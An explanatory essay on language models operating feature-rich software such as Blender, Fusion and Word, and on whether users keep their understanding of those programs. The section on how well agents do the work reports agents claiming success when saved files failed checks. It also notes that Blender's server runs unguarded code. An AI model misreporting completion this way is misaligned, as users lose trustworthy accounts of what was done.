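# Direct control of complex software by language models, and what happens to users' understanding

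## What direct control means and why it is disputed

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now operate other programs for people. The person describes the result they want in plain language, and the model retouches a photograph in Photoshop, builds a part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program or fills in a spreadsheet. Supporters expect this to let people use difficult software they would never have learned. Critics expect users to lose their understanding of programs they depend on, and would rather have models help people do the work themselves.

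Both approaches appear in a set of connectors that the AI company Anthropic released on 28 April 2026 to link its model Claude to creative software. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work*, the connector for Ableton Live, a music production program, bases Claude's answers on the official documentation. The connector for Autodesk Fusion, a CAD program, lets designers and engineers create and modify 3D models through conversation. The directory entry for the music connector, Anthropic's *Ableton Knowledge* (2026), lists nine tools. Eight of them search manuals, release notes, help articles or videos, and none of the nine can change a song. Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026) describes a link to a live session, in which Claude sends commands and the geometry changes in the user's design window.

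The Fusion connector is a direct control interface, which lets a language model itself make changes inside a program. The model may do this by generating code, simulating clicks, or calling the program's API (application programming interface), the set of commands the program accepts from other software. The Ableton connector is an assistive interface, in which the model explains, points or automates small steps while the user carries out the task. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction.

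The same model can explain a program to its users or control it directly. TypingMind's *Ableton MCP* lists an open-source server with 16 tools through which Claude can edit an Ableton session, so a musician can have either kind of interface to the same software. The Blender connector in the April release both helps 3D artists understand a complicated scene and writes scripts that change many objects at once.

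Blender, Photoshop, Excel and Fusion are feature-rich software, programs with hundreds of functions that take long practice to master. A model working in one of them often acts as an agent, meaning that it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal and reads the result of each. The Blender and Fusion connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering a program's functions and data to language models, so other companies' models can use them too. Anthropic is not the only company connecting models to such software. By August 2026, Photoshop, Premiere and about seventy other Adobe tools were available inside ChatGPT, as May reported in *You can now plug Adobe straight into ChatGPT* (2026). In November, Adobe (2026) previewed a way for outside agents to use Creative Cloud tools locally. EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud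 Apps* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for a private beta.

### What it takes to understand a tool

Understanding a tool means being able to predict what an operation will do, check its result, repair a fault, and carry on without help.

An example from the study by Khurana and colleagues illustrates all four. Their fully automatic assistant for Google Sheets coloured the entire sheet when it should have coloured only the values above 40 in column C. A user who understands conditional formatting, the feature that colours cells by rule, can predict that a rule without a condition will colour every cell in its range. They can check the sheet by looking for coloured cells with values of 40 or less. They can repair the rule by adding the condition and limiting the range to column C, and they can write the rule themselves if the assistant is down.

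A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An art director who has never opened Photoshop can often check a retouched portrait by eye, but can do none of the other three things. Someone who has memorised a sequence of clicks can carry on without help for years without being able to predict what will happen when the structure of the data changes. Anyone who claims that direct control damages "understanding" therefore needs to specify which ability it damages. A user's confidence, or their sense of having followed along, doesn't establish whether any of these abilities has been damaged.

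### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Interface researchers already had terms for the work that a model takes over. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two gulfs between a person and a machine, which later writers usually credit to Donald Norman. The gulf of execution runs from the person's goal to the state of the system, and the person has to work out how to do what they want. The gulf of evaluation runs from the state of the system back to the goal, and the person has to work out whether what they did worked.

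Their example of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate. The gauge provides all the necessary information, but in the wrong form. A dial that showed the rate would shorten the distance between what the display shows and what the operator needs to know.

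Designers can narrow the gulf by offering commands that match how people think about the task and displays that show what people want to know. Users can also learn to cross it through practice. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that their fingers have typed the command. The program feels direct to this person because they have learned to cross the gulf without noticing, but the gulf is as wide as ever. Hutchins and colleagues warn designers against taking credit for this feeling of directness.

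A model with direct control closes most of the gulf of execution. Someone who wants rounded edges on a bracket no longer has to know that Fusion calls the operation a fillet, or where to find the command. Asking is still difficult, and *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) divides this difficulty into three gaps: knowing what the model can do, how to phrase the request, and what to expect back and how to judge it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that the difficulty returns at every step where the user has to intervene.

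The gulf of evaluation remains, since the bracket may look right on the screen but have a wall one millimetre too thin. Direct control can even widen this gulf, because the model produces so much at once. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) gives the example of an AI that writes hundreds of lines of code in seconds, all of which the user then has to verify. People working by hand see the effect of each step and catch some mistakes that way, whereas someone who delegates may see only the finished object. The model can help by explaining what it did or pointing out a fault, but the user then has to evaluate the explanation as well as the result.

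With direct control, users have much less need for two of the four abilities, predicting and managing alone, but they still have to check. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether people can keep the ability to check while they stop practising the rest.

### The debate of 1997

An earlier version of the dispute took place on stage, twice, in January and March 1997. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory defended software agents, which in those days were not language models but programs that learned a user's habits and acted on them. (The terms invite confusion. In direct *manipulation* the user's own hand moves the object on the screen, which makes it close to the opposite of direct *control* by a model.)

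Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems with rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and immediate feedback. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he argued for such systems largely by demonstration. One display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days each had waited for a decision on treatment. His team took odd lines in the plot for a bug, but clicking on them showed that they were drug arrests from one county, all brought in on the same day. He argued that nobody would have thought to program an agent to look for this pattern, whereas a person can see it in a tenth of a second. He also argued on moral grounds that users who can see what a system is doing feel in control of it, and that people who are in control can take responsibility for their decisions. He said that responsibility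 would be the central issue in the debate.

Maes replied that this style of interface no longer suited the way people used computers. Computers now connected them to a vast, changing and unstructured network, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of than before. She argued that when people have too much to keep track of, they have to delegate. One of her group's agents would haggle over the sale of a second-hand CD for two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9, without the owner having to think about it.

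She partly agreed with the objection that agents make the user dumb, which she attributed mainly to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. She said that a driver who never repairs their car will not learn about car repair, but that this is no problem as long as a mechanic is always available, and the driver can learn about other things instead. She herself would not want to fix the engine even if she had a perfect interface to it.

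Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Shneiderman recounted that a colleague used it to photograph the speakers during the debate, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on a small area in the centre of the frame. He concluded that agents don't always do what we expect and that it takes some knowledge to use them well.

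Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and said users must be able to bypass them, understand them and take back control. Shneiderman accepted automation "below the table" so long as the part the user sees stays predictable. Maes thought much of their disagreement came from the problems each had chosen. Shneiderman worked on well-organised data for professionals, while Maes worked on the open web for untrained people and had deliberately picked uses where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending the wrong page. The connectors of 2026 extend delegation to professional software, where a mistake can end up in a manufactured part.

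### The argument against direct control

Critics today add to Shneiderman's concern about control a concern about knowledge. Set in order, their case has five claims:

1. **Users delegate operations.** They hand the model steps that they would otherwise have carried out themselves.
2. **They therefore learn and retain less.** People mostly learn software by doing things in it. Khurana and colleagues argue that full automation tends to skip the intermediate steps from which users would have picked up a program's features and vocabulary.
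3. **They check less well.** *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of computer help for people who use screen readers, makes the connection from the other end: step-by-step guidance builds the knowledge with which a user can judge an AI's answers. Without that knowledge users drift into over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or without the checking its error rate calls for.
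4. **Errors get through and do damage.** The wrong formula goes into the budget, or the script overwrites the only copy of a file.
5. **Shared knowledge of the program shrinks.** Fewer people can write a tutorial, answer a question on a forum or help the colleague at the next desk, so those who still want to learn find it harder.

In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, Wattenberger describes a scale that runs from people doing a task themselves with a tool to a machine doing all of it. The middle is a "no man's land" where the person still has to make decisions but no longer controls the outcome. Wattenberger is happy to automate rote work that needs no human input, but objects to half-automated work, where people end up pressing buttons and grading the output.

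Each step in the argument needs its own evidence, because any one could be false while the others are true. Users might delegate a great deal and still learn by watching. A person who knows little about Fusion can still check the finished bracket by measuring it with a calliper. Unchecked work can do harm only if the model has made a mistake, so the damage depends on error rates and stakes as well as on the user. And people could stop using the forums even if nobody ever suffered a serious error.

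### The argument for it

People mostly use a feature-rich program to make something, such as a picture, a part design or a budget, and learn the program because they have to. If a model can produce the result for them, the hours saved are a real gain, and they may well have something better to learn. Normally a person has to know that something is possible, learn how to do it, and then do it. Anand, who teaches software tools, skipped the learning when he asked Claude to visualise an audio clip. Claude made a dozen versions with ffmpeg, a command-line media program that he hadn't known could do this. He calls this fantastic, and adds that it makes a mess of how he teaches.

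Most people have never understood every tool they use, either. Many office workers depend on a spreadsheet that somebody else built. Computing has advanced largely by hiding details from users. Shneiderman's example of acceptable automation was saving a file, where the system manages disk space and compression out of sight and the user only needs the file to be there afterwards. Hutchins and colleagues likewise considered it progress when a higher-level language moved the work of translation from the user to the machine. They doubted that people should do everything by hand and thought a script was better for repetitive operations.

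The critics' comparison also leaves out the many users who would not have learned the program anyway. In a November 2026 TechRadar interview, *'We like transparency, but we also like control'*, Adobe product director Zorana Gee said that some customers still want "knobs and controls". Others lack the time or expertise to learn a complicated application. These people have no skill to lose, and their alternative to a model is to hire someone or go without.

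Writing for Autodesk, Idriss (2026) suggests in *Fusion Comes to Claude for Creative Work* that professional teams relieved of mechanical steps may spend more time evaluating ideas and making decisions. That would mean better checking, not the worse checking critics predict. Users can also still learn under direct control, because the model that builds a part can explain how it did so, and Anthropic advertises Claude as an on-demand tutor for the programs it operates. Users who don't want to understand the tool are like Maes's driver, who never learned to fix an engine and calls a mechanic when it stops.

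## How a language model operates an application

A language model only produces text. To change a drawing or a spreadsheet, it depends on other software that turns some of that text into commands and sends the results back to the model. The design of this software determines which parts of the application the model can change, how much of the work the user can watch, and whether the user can reverse it.

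### From a request to a changed file

Suppose someone asks a language model to make a tree in Blender. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation calls the application they type into, such as Claude Desktop, the host. The host connects to servers, which are small programs, often running on the user's own computer, that offer the model functions called tools.

The host first requests a list of available tools from the server, using a message called "tools/list" in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of what it does and the parameters it takes. The host then gives the model these entries along with the user's request.

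Blender has thousands of operations, too many to describe to a model at once. A developer's project on Google's AI forum, *Control Blender 3D using Gemini/LLMs via Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, therefore gives the model three general tools, which search for an operation, look up its parameters and execute it. In the developer's example, Google's Gemini model looks up an operation called "primitive_cone_add" and receives its parameters, including radius and depth. It then writes a call with the operation's name and a radius of 1. Blender makes the cone and returns a confirmation. The model reads the confirmation and either makes another call or stops. In this case, it stops and sends the user the message "Tree created!"

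The call is a short piece of structured text. An example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog names a tool, "search", and supplies one argument, "otters". The server must then pass the command to the program. In Conare's *Blend AI MCP Server*, the server checks the values and sends the command to an add-on inside Blender. The add-on runs it through Blender's Python programming interface.

A success message may mean only that the command ran. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn a chair in Blender to face a table. When the agent was not allowed to read the state of the scene, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees and received a success message, but the chair was still 90 degrees off. When it was allowed to, it first looked up the chair's orientation, then set the rotation accordingly and checked the saved file.

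### Named functions, free code and clicks

The cone call used a named function with set parameters. A model can also write its own code for the program to run, or click and type in the program's windows. MCP doesn't determine which of these a connector offers, because a tool can be anything from "add a cone" to "run this code". Glama's *BlenderMCP* lists a server with both kinds of tool, plus a set of pre-approved operations as a safer alternative to code.

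With named functions, the model can do only what the server's author has included. *Blender AI MCP* favors this restriction over free code because Blender's programming interface changes between versions, many operations fail when the wrong object or mode is active, and a failed script gives weak feedback. A server can also check a call before it reaches Blender. In one server that Glama describes, a validator rejects bad values with an error message, and the model corrects the call on its next attempt. Users can follow a log of such calls without reading code, provided they know what the operations do. How much they can undo depends on the server's author, who may leave out destructive functions or make each call a single step in the program's undo history.

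A model that writes free-form code can reach almost anything in Blender that a script can. Blender's own MCP server runs code in this way. The Blender project warns that there are no guards to stop the generated code from deleting the user's data or sending it to a remote location, and recommends using a virtual machine or a system without access to sensitive information. Blender's undo command can reverse a change to the scene, but it can't restore a file that a script has deleted.

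The user sees the script. *LL3M*, an early system that built 3D models by writing Blender code, presented this as an advantage because an artist can read and edit the code. The script is a fuller record than any log of clicks for someone who knows Python, but an artist who doesn't can judge the work only by the finished scene.

A model that operates an application by clicking receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and then receives a new screenshot. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic pioneered this kind of agent with a beta programme in 2024. The Decoder's *Microsoft finds API agents are faster but GUI agents more flexible* compares clicking with function calls for scheduling an event. An agent with an API may need one call, while a clicking agent opens the calendar, finds the right screen and fills in the form.

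A clicking agent can use anything a person can use with a mouse and keyboard, including programs that have no API. Its changes generally go into the program's undo history as if the user had made them. It also uses the same menus as the user, so someone watching could learn where a command is, which a function call or script wouldn't show them. But people often don't watch. Early agents took over the pointer and keyboard, so people moved them into virtual machines, according to Cua, which makes software for such agents.

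Agents that can control an application in several ways tend to combine them. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 25 of 28 tasks on a Mac. Half of its calls went through the accessibility layer, which describes buttons and fields as text for screen readers. Another 29% were typed commands, and 22% used the screen. The mix also varies by model. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used nearly three quarters of its calls to look at the screen or act on it, while Claude Opus 5 divided its calls more evenly between the screen and code. Models may not use named functions even when they have access to them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong models called the available MCP tools on only 36.3% of tasks. Two people who make the same request to different models may therefore see quite different things happen.

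### How well agents do the work

Agents have become good at short desktop tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, at 86.0% and the best system of any kind at 90.2%. These scores partly measure scripting. Epoch AI estimates that an agent could do about 45% of the tasks in OSWorld, the underlying benchmark, entirely or mostly by typing commands and scripts into a terminal.

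Long tasks remain much harder. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, *OSWorld2.0* reported that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. By late November, Steel's leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, though the Fable result was on modified tasks with modified grading.

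Partial scores, which count how many of a task's requirements the agent met, are far higher. The same run of Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, at roughly 40 minutes per task. So on a long task, an agent usually produces a file that meets most of the requirements, and someone still has to find the ones it missed.

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it completed the task. Snorkel AI set agents 25 expert tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards. Agents declared the task complete in nine runs, but five of those runs failed the check, typically because the agent relied on its own account of its actions when it could have read the true values from the program. Wu and colleagues counted 581 runs in which an agent reported success but the saved file failed. The agent had done some kind of check in 569 of them.

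Part of the trouble lies in the programs, which can make it hard for agents, as for people, to tell what their actions have done, a problem known as the gulf of evaluation. Wu and colleagues found that QGIS, a mapping program, has a command for setting the angle of a fill pattern but none for reading it, so an agent checking its work must extract the value from the individual symbol layers. When the researchers prohibited commands that read a file's state, the success rate across eight programs fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, and in spreadsheets it fell by about half.

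Two studies from 2026 compare the routes directly. Wu and colleagues compared free code with named commands that their system had generated from each running program. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) compared named commands with clicks, using the same starting files and automatic checks for both. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Comparison | Named commands | Free code | Clicks |
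|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 368 tasks in eight programs | 72.3 | 68.5 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, Blender only | 45.7 | 54.3 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 tasks in 18 programs | 48.2 | – | 59.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, CAD and 3D only | 67.3 | – | 63.3 |

Wu and colleagues' figures are for a small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and count a task as done if any of three attempts succeeded. Zhou and colleagues' figures are for the best model on each route. All the models in the table now have stronger successors, so the reasons for the differences matter more than the percentages.

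Named commands fail mostly when the one a task needs is missing. Zhou and colleagues found that the commands available to their agents could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. After they filled the gaps, using their knowledge of what the checks required, success rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. Many Blender operations are also hard to package as self-contained commands, because they depend on which objects the user has selected and which editing mode is on. Free-form code works better for these operations, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 71.4% of the Blender tasks by writing code.

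Agents that operate software by clicking fail in different ways. In a sample of 80 failed runs, 61% went wrong in the sequence of steps, for instance by skipping a confirmation or stopping early, and in the rest the agent couldn't find the right control. Precise clicking may no longer be much of an obstacle. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same operations through a screen and through an API, and the scores were within four points of each other. The tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and picking out objects in custom software that had only the controls it needed, so they didn't test whether the model could find one command among menus like Blender's.

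### Fewer polygons on distant objects

Blender builds objects from meshes of small flat faces, or polygons. More polygons give finer detail but take more memory and slow the program. An artist with a scene that runs slowly might ask a language model to "reduce the polygons on distant objects".

The model would begin by reading the scene: where the camera is, how far away each object lies and how many faces it has. It has to decide what counts as distant, since the artist didn't say. Then it can use Blender's Decimate modifier, which simplifies a mesh. A modifier is an operation that Blender recalculates whenever it displays an object, leaving the stored mesh as it was. For a building with 50,000 faces, the code might be:

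```
m = building.modifiers.new(name="Decimate", type='DECIMATE')
m.ratio = 0.2
bpy.ops.object.modifier_apply(modifier="Decimate")
```

The first two lines add the modifier and set it to keep about a fifth of the faces. Blender now shows roughly 10,000 faces, but the file still holds the original 50,000, and the artist can get them back by raising the ratio or deleting the modifier. The third line applies the modifier to the active object. Blender then replaces the stored mesh with the simplified one and removes the modifier from the object's list.

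The third line doesn't change the picture, but it matters perhaps a month later, when the director wants a closer shot and the building has jagged edges. The artist can fix them by changing one number if the modifier is still there, but needs an older copy of the file if the model applied it. Undo won't help, because Blender discards its undo history when the file is closed, and the automatic backup normally goes back only one save.

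Applying the modifier makes the file smaller, and Blender no longer has to recalculate its effect, so an artist may want this for a finished scene. But the request doesn't specify whether to apply it. An artist who knows the difference can add "but don't apply the modifier", or check afterwards whether Decimate is still in the list of modifiers. Someone who has never heard of modifiers could still ask the model to keep the originals, but would first have to suspect that they might be lost.

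Decimate may also be the wrong tool. The Blender project's page for the MCP server shows a model analysing a classroom scene for objects that have many polygons but look small in the camera view. One object that stood out was a flat alphabet with 20,000 polygons, which the project suggests replacing with an image. The other was a coat with 37,000, most of them added by another modifier, Subsurf, to make the surface smoother. The simplest fix for the coat is to turn Subsurf down.

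The model's analysis left out a modifier called Solidify, which doubles the coat's polygons, because the model counted only modifiers that affect the editing view. The developers who published the example could spot the omission because they knew that Blender can use different modifiers for editing and for the final image.

### One connection for help and for control

Blender's server runs whatever code the model writes, but its developers present it mainly as an aid to understanding. Anthropic's *Blender* (2026), the directory entry for the connector, likewise says it improves access to documentation and lets users "explore and understand complex setups". Most of the published uses fit that description, such as finding the seven objects that use a certain material or naming the object with the most polygons.

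In another published use, the model explains a node setup, a diagram of linked operations, that scatters pebbles over the ground. It draws coloured frames around parts of the diagram and writes a long explanation into the file, so it needs the ability to change the file even when it is teaching. The explanation is detailed and mostly easy to follow, but it contradicts itself. The overall density setting is placed at the second of two multiplications in the outline and at the first in the notes. The result is the same either way, but a learner trying to adjust the setup might go to the wrong node.

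Two renaming examples show that the difference between help and control may be small. One prompt tells the model to fix typing errors in the names of a scene's parts and report what it changed. The other tells it to suggest more descriptive names "and apply if approved", so the user sees that "Area" is to become "LGT-sun-key" before it happens. In both cases, the model uses the same server and has the same power to rename things.

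However, "if approved" is only an instruction to the model. The server doesn't block a renaming script that arrives without approval. Designers who want a firmer limit can build it into the server, as with the Ableton connector, whose tools can't change a song. They can also build it into the host, which can hold back a call until the user approves it.

The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, but it doesn't prescribe how applications should involve the user. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, explains that this version lets an agent pause for approval without keeping a connection to the server open.

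A host connected to Blender's server could therefore handle the request about distant objects in several ways. It could have the model list the heaviest ones and explain where to find the Decimate modifier, leaving the artist to add it. The model could instead propose the modifier and wait for approval, or run all three lines of code and report that the scene now has fewer polygons.

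## What direct control gives users, and whether they need to understand the tool

An artist who lets a language model handle the distant objects in Blender gets a faster scene without learning what a modifier is. Critics consider this a missed chance to learn, while supporters say the artist can spend the time saved on the scene itself. Supporters are also thinking of people who would otherwise never have opened Blender.

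### Time and effort

To put a small table in a Word document, a person clicks Insert, then Table, then a size. An agent that works by clicking has to call its language model before each click, which is slow and gives it several chances to make a mistake. *AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for Microsoft Word that uses the program's API where possible and clicks only when necessary.

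The agent prepares by following Word's help pages or trying things out on sample documents. It turns what works into short functions and tests each one before adding it to a library. Its first function for highlighting text opened the Home ribbon and clicked the highlight button. The system then used Word's documentation to rewrite the function so that it set the colour directly. After exploring with 347 documents, it had 73 functions.

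Lu and colleagues tested AXIS with 20 people who had used Word before. The participants did five tasks by hand, then gave the same tasks to an agent that clicks through the interface and to AXIS. One easy task was to add a header and footer, and one hard task combined a table, A4 paper, vertical text and a watermark.

| | By hand | Clicking agent | AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, seconds | 61.8 | 104.6 | 18.2 |
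| Hard tasks, seconds | 167.6 | 155.5 | 57.1 |
| Easy tasks, % successful | 100 | 75 | 98.3 |
| Hard tasks, % successful | 97.5 | 45 | 95 |

AXIS cut task time by 65 to 70%. Lu and colleagues also report that cognitive workload, which they measured with a standard questionnaire, fell by 38 to 53%. On the hard tasks, participants rated the mental demand at 70 out of 100 when they worked by hand and 7.5 when they used the agents.

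These early figures come from a model released in May 2024 and tasks that take a person under three minutes. The set-up also favoured the agents, because participants typed in tasks from a printed list and spent no time working out what to ask for. On a wider set of 50 Word tasks, AXIS succeeded 84% of the time.

Newer agents take on much longer work. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. The user also doesn't have to be present while the agent works. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Many of those who tried OpenAI's Operator thought they could click through websites faster themselves, but some added that speed mattered less if the agent could run in the background. Such an agent saves the user's attention, but any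 time spent checking the result reduces that saving.

In the AXIS study, Lu and colleagues also asked participants how much effort they had put into learning. The agents reduced that effort, especially on the hard tasks, which Lu and colleagues count as a benefit. A critic would call it a drawback, since people learn where the watermark command is by hunting for it. The data fit both views, because Lu and colleagues didn't test what participants could do in Word afterwards.

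### People who could not do the work otherwise

Direct control saves the most time for people who would otherwise have to learn the program first. Suppose it takes twenty hours to learn enough Fusion to design a simple part. Learning it is soon worth the time for someone who designs a part every week, but not for someone who wants one replacement knob for an oven and will have forgotten most of what they learned by the time the next knob breaks. This may partly explain why some participants in Khurana and colleagues' experiment preferred the fully automatic assistant.

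The newcomers in Shome and colleagues' study each attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making a slide deck, and budgeting $2,000 for their own development. They used Operator or Manus, another commercial agent, and mostly succeeded, though the researchers had picked tasks they knew to be doable. Manus did best at slides. Its users gave it 90.6 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and one said the deck would have taken them "days or weeks". The decks were much better than what the users would have made themselves, but hardly any users would have presented theirs without editing, because the slides had too much text or poor images.

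For some disabled people, the interface itself is the obstacle. Moving one corner of a mesh in Blender takes steady pointing, which a person with a tremor may be unable to do even if they know exactly which corner to move. A spoken request removes the need to point. In the AXIS study, ratings of physical demand on the hard tasks fell from 57.5 to 6.3 with the agents. Lu and colleagues recruited through social media and did not set out to study disability, so this result suggests where the benefit to disabled people would come from, but not how large it would be.

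An animator who loses the use of their hands still knows Blender. They can predict what an operation will do, check the result and say how to repair it. They have lost only the ability to work the controls, and a model can restore much of that. The critics' main worry hardly applies here, because the person already understands the tool and would have to stop using it without the model.

The case is harder for a blind person, who can easily ask for a chart but can't see whether its labels overlap. If they ask the model that drew it, they depend on the kind of self-report that Wu and colleagues found unreliable. A separate program that reads the values and positions from the file would be a better check. So direct control helps disabled users most when they know the program or have an independent way to check the work.

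Everyone has more to learn when work spans several programs. A monthly report may start in a customer database, pass through a spreadsheet and end up in slides and an email, and knowing where to find commands in the spreadsheet helps little with the database. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for this kind of work, including updating customer records, organising a calendar and drafting research summaries in the user's email. Shome and colleagues' participants had most success with holiday planning, which required the agent to search several travel websites and combine what it found.

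Moving between programs also means logging in to them. Operator repeatedly asked people making slides to take over and sign in to Google Slides. Some took this as a request to make the slides themselves, and one complained that the agent was throwing the job back at them. Others didn't want to give an agent their password.

### Compilers, calculators and language models

The more general argument for direct control is that people have always used tools without knowing how they work. Few programmers can read the machine code that their programs become. They write a line such as `total = price * quantity`, and a compiler, the program that translates it for the processor, determines where to store each number and which instructions to use. Early programmers had to work this out themselves. Similarly, an engineer designing a bridge can press the square-root key on a calculator without knowing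 a method for finding square roots, and has more time to think about the bridge. On this view, people who use Blender through a language model don't need to think about its menus.

The main reply is that a compiler follows rules. The programming language's definition fixes what the line means, and whichever instructions the compiler chooses must produce the result that the definition calls for. A request in English has no such definition. "Make the headings stand out" could mean bold type, larger type or a different colour, and a model might choose bold today and blue tomorrow.

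One of Shome and colleagues' participants asked an agent for a slide deck about bats and got a series of bat photographs with very little text. The participant complained that the agent had assumed they were an expert who could talk over the pictures. They hadn't thought to say how much they knew about bats, so the agent had to guess, whereas a compiler doesn't need to guess how much a programmer knows about a program's subject.

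Variation and ambiguity are different problems, though the reply tends to treat them as one. A model that always turned headings blue would be consistent but still wrong for someone who wanted them bold. A fairly simple remedy for variation is to have the model write a formula or script and then reuse it. A formula that adds up each month's invoices follows fixed rules whoever wrote it, so its owner has to check one formula instead of a new answer every month. To check it, they need to be able to read it, or at least test it on figures whose total they already know.

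Ambiguity is harder to remove. Users can specify more, if they know what there is to specify, or the model can ask. One participant in the study was annoyed that the agent looked for a hotel room without asking whether they wanted one bed or two. Anybody can easily answer that question, but "Should I apply the modifier?" is easy to answer only with an explanation of what would be lost.

Users may have less need to understand the tool if the model makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose a bookkeeper copying figures by hand gets 10 in 1,000 wrong and a model gets 2 wrong. Handing over the job removes four fifths of the errors, even if nobody checks the results. If the bookkeeper knows enough to catch half of the model's errors, that knowledge prevents one more error per 1,000 figures. Whether that is worth weeks of learning depends on how much harm an error does. Compilers also have bugs,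 but so few that programmers whose programs fail look for the fault in their own code first. As models become more reliable, they become more like compilers for work where the request is clear.

Two things count against relying on the average. A tired person's slips are scattered, whereas a model that misreads the date format may misread it in every row, so a low error rate across many jobs can still mean one ruined file. And reliability in carrying out a request doesn't settle what the user meant by it, on which the user remains the authority. (On what will work, the model may well know better. Someone who asks for a one-millimetre wall may not know that it will snap.)

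Users have less need to understand the tool where its output can be checked automatically. Software can check that every wall of a bracket meets a minimum thickness, or compare a spreadsheet's total with the bank statement. If the check covers everything that matters, the user has no more need to know how the model produced the result than a programmer has to read machine code.

But a check covers only what its author thought of. In the Blender example, a comparison of the picture before and after would pass whether or not the model had applied the modifier. Whoever writes a check to catch this has to know the difference between an applied and an unapplied modifier, but that needn't be the artist. A studio's technical director or the company that makes the connector could write the check once for everyone. Programmers came to trust compilers they had never examined in much the same way. Direct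 control without understanding is safest where knowledgeable people have written such checks, but much of the software that agents now operate has no comparable set.

### What users knew before

Supporters of direct control can also point out that most people knew little about their software before models arrived. Everyone in the AXIS study had used Word before, some of them daily. The hard tasks still took them nearly three minutes each by hand, and they found them mentally demanding, even though the tasks involved ordinary features such as a watermark or a red rectangle. Using a program for years evidently doesn't teach people the parts they seldom need. When they do need one, they search the web, ask a colleague or start from an old file that already has it.

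Sometimes users give the whole job to somebody else. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%. A manager who now sends sales figures to a model instead of an analyst has lost no skill with spreadsheets, because the analyst was the one using the spreadsheets.

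The team may still have lost something. The analyst knew how the figures were produced, and could point out that two regions counted returns differently or that the manager was asking the wrong question. Supporters are probably right that the average user has little knowledge to lose, but the loss would be more serious among the few people in each office who do know the program, and among the beginners who would have become experts by doing the small jobs that now go to a model. How much beginners fail to learn this way is a question for experiments, and it remains open even if most users never understood their software.

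Users could also lose the option of doing the work by hand. Lu and colleagues suggest that software companies use AXIS to find parts of an interface that people no longer need, which the companies could then simplify or remove. They class a menu or button as non-essential if API calls can replace both it and everything beneath it, as with Word's menu of highlight colours. These changes would make a crowded program easier to look at. But if the menu were removed, even people who remembered it couldn't use it when the model was unavailable or kept choosing the wrong colour.

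### Where agents fall short of professionals

How much an office needs its expert depends on how often the agent needs correcting. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tried to find out in October 2026 by giving six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the output against Epoch's requirements for its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

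Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so this result doesn't put the models two thirds of the way to automation. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

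Some failures are easy to see. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's house style, the model included so much information that the chart no longer communicated anything well. Anyone could tell that the designer's simple version was better, even without knowing how to draw a chart.

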